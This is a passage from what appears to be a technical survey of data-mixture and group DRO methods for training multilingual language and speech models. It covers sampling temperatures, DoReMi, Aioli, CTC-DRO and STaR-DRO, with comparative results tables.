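| Infinite (equal sampling) | 50% | 5,000 |

Sampling temperatures vary widely in practice. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, uses a temperature of 1.21. This lowers the share of English only from 94.3% to 89.7%. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) also uses an intermediate setting for recognising Chinese dialects, because equal sampling risks overfitting the smallest datasets.

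Sampling languages more evenly can also harm the large ones, because they get less of the training. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), raising the sampling temperature from 1.43 to 3.33 lowered perplexity in the low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22, but raised it in one of the high-resource languages from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers also tried UniMax, which limits how often a small language's text can repeat and divides the remaining training equally among the other languages. This also harmed the high-resource languages. Because the developers cared more about those languages, they decided not to upsample the small ones.

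Changing the mix of languages during training can also limit repetition. *mmBERT* (2025) starts with 60 languages, expands to 110, and includes all 1,833 only in the last stage. Over the three stages, the sampling temperature rises from about 1.4 to 3.3, which makes sampling more even across languages. Li and colleagues had done the opposite, starting with nearly equal sampling and ending with natural proportions. Both schedules upsample the smallest languages heavily for only part of training.

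### Using group DRO to choose a mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text a language model should see from each domain. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using each domain's excess loss, which is this model's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole of step 2, and train a large model on text sampled in those proportions.

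This resembles minimising regret, with the reference model's loss standing in for the lowest achievable loss.

On the Pile, a collection of 22 domains, models with 280 million parameters were used to choose the training mixture for a model with 8 billion. The largest source of web text grew from 11% of the mixture to 61%, while scientific papers from ArXiv shrank from 10.5% to 0.4%. All eight domains with shares below 1% grew, from a combined 3.9% to 12.6%. Compared with the Pile's default mixture, the new one lowered perplexity in every domain and raised average accuracy on five language tests by 6.5 percentage points. Choosing the mixture took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

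Group DRO was better for choosing the mixture than for training a model directly. A 1-billion-parameter model trained by group DRO had higher perplexity than the baseline in all 22 domains, while a model of the same size trained normally on the mixture group DRO chose beat the baseline in 19. Xie and colleagues suspect that the results differ because group DRO weights the loss, whereas normal training samples the data according to the mixture.

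Later comparisons with equal weights were less favourable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, tested DoReMi on six combinations of SlimPajama domains, using models with 160 million parameters:

| Domains | Average perplexity, equal weights | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
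| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.7 |

"Aioli: A Unified Optimization Framework for Language Model Data Mixing" compares four existing methods and a search over ten mixtures with equal weights on six combinations of data sources. None of them beat equal weights on all six. One weakness of DoReMi is that it considers only a domain's own excess loss, not whether training on that domain helps the others. The paper's own method, Aioli, estimates these effects during training by trying different mixtures for short periods. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, but by an average of only 0.27 points of test perplexity.

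These tests measured average perplexity, whereas DoReMi aims to reduce the highest excess loss. But the DoReMi mixture did not help C4, the domain with the highest perplexity, either. In *TANDEM*'s test on all seven domains, with plenty of data, perplexity on C4 was 82.6 with the DoReMi mixture and 66.4 with equal weights, and only GitHub improved. These later results do not contradict the gains on the Pile, where the baseline was a mixture set by hand and the final model was 50 times as large. On another dataset, Xie and colleagues found that the first round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy on language tests as equal weights. A second round, starting from the new weights, did better.

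Small domains can also make the reference model unreliable. In TANDEM's 300-million-token test with a 1-billion-parameter model, DoReMi's perplexity was 56.5, compared with 29.9 for equal weights. The reference model had been trained with equal weights and had overfitted the small domains, so its low losses there were misleading. Replacing it with one trained on natural proportions reduced DoReMi's perplexity to 26.1.

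### Speech losses that are not comparable

In speech recognition, the raw losses of different languages are hard to compare. Many systems use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the model predicts a character or a blank for each short slice of audio. CTC adds up the probabilities of all sequences that produce the correct transcription, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this total.

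Longer recordings usually have a higher loss. Suppose a model gives the correct symbol a probability of 99% in every slice. Counting only one possible sequence, the loss is 2.5 for 250 slices and 5.0 for 500, although the model is equally accurate on both. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found that group DRO gave Spanish extra weight because its recordings were long, even though Spanish was among the languages the models recognised best. Dividing the loss by the length did not solve the problem. Languages and recording conditions also differ in irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate for speech.

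They made two changes to group DRO. First, every batch contains a single language and about 50 seconds of audio, whether in a few long recordings or many short ones. The algorithm adds up the losses in each batch and updates the language weights only after it has seen every language. Second, the update grows more slowly for languages that already have a large weight. It multiplies each weight by:

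exp(η × L_g / (q_g + α))

Here L_g is the language's loss, q_g is its current weight, η is the step size and α controls the smoothing. With constant losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, group DRO would eventually give all the weight to the third language. With α = 0.1, the weights instead settle at 6%, 23% and 71%. As α approaches zero, the weights become proportional to the losses, so training in effect minimises the sum of the squared losses. This is a compromise between minimising the average loss and minimising the highest one.

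Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages. The table shows the character error rate for the worst language in each set. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcription, so it can exceed 100%.

| Language set | MMS, baseline | MMS, group DRO | MMS, CTC-DRO | XLS-R, baseline | XLS-R, group DRO | XLS-R, CTC-DRO |
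|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 64.9% | 78.4% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 25.6% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% |

Every language had one hour of training audio in these tests, so the languages differed in difficulty but not in the amount of data. The researchers repeated the test on the first two sets with up to nine hours for some languages. Group DRO raised the average error in all 14 combinations of model and data, and the worst language's error in seven of them. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14.

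With ordinary training, the extra audio raised XLS-R's error for Cantonese, the weakest language, from 68.8% to 97.2% on the second set. CTC-DRO limited the error to 51.4%, the method's largest improvement over the baseline.

Removing either change raised the worst error on the fifth set with MMS, from 57.5% to 84.6% without the matched batches and to 102.1% without the smoothed update. Group DRO often gave nearly all the weight to one language for long periods.

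Model selection may have exaggerated CTC-DRO's advantage over the baseline. The researchers picked the baseline's checkpoint by overall validation loss, but those of both robust methods by error on the worst-performing language. This difference does not affect the comparison between CTC-DRO and group DRO.

### Keeping small-batch noise out of the group weights

Group weights can also become unstable when batches contain too few examples of a group. *STaR-DRO* addresses this when fine-tuning language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Its groups are nine categories of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision, rather than data sources. The most common category has 930 annotations and the rarest has 26.

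The method changes group DRO in four ways:

1. It keeps a running average of each group's loss, which stays the same when the group is absent from a batch.
2. It divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the current batch, so that high losses from early in training have less influence.
3. It uses an update that can reduce the group weights of easier groups to exactly zero.
4. It converts the group weights into limited multipliers for the training loss. A group at or below an equal share has a multiplier of 1, and one with a larger share has a higher multiplier, up to a chosen maximum.

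With nine groups and a maximum of 10, a group with 20% of the weight has a multiplier of 2.6. Easier groups keep a multiplier of 1, so the model still learns from them. But the method divides the total loss by the sum of the multipliers, so the easier groups lose influence relative to the harder ones.

The table gives F1 scores for the main categories and the 38 subcategories:

| Llama model | Main, ERM | Main, group DRO | Main, STaR-DRO | Sub, ERM | Sub, group DRO | Sub, STaR-DRO |
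|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

STaR-DRO beat group DRO in every case. It also beat ERM in every case except on the main categories with the smallest model, where the paper's text claims an improvement but its figures give STaR-DRO 77.78 and ERM 77.86.

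STaR-DRO's advantage over group DRO came from the frequent categories. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the average validation loss on frequent categories was 0.358 with ERM, 0.332 with group DRO and 0.309 with STaR-DRO. On rare categories, the losses were 0.313, 0.286 and 0.286. The running average did help on rare categories, where removing it raised the loss to 0.298. However, it reduces only the noise between batches, not the uncertainty from having few examples in total.

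### Weighting individual examples

JTT does not appear in the main comparisons of *DoReMi*, *Aioli*, *TANDEM*, *CTC-DRO* or *STaR-DRO*. Its error set is also hard to define for these tasks. A language model often fails to predict the next token because several continuations are reasonable, so upweighting its mistakes would favour unpredictable text. In speech recognition, most long transcriptions contain at least one wrong character, so nearly all of them could enter the error set.

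*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learns weights for individual examples in large datasets, based on how much each example improves performance on a small, trusted dataset rather than on a first model's mistakes. A source would benefit only if the trusted dataset represented it well.
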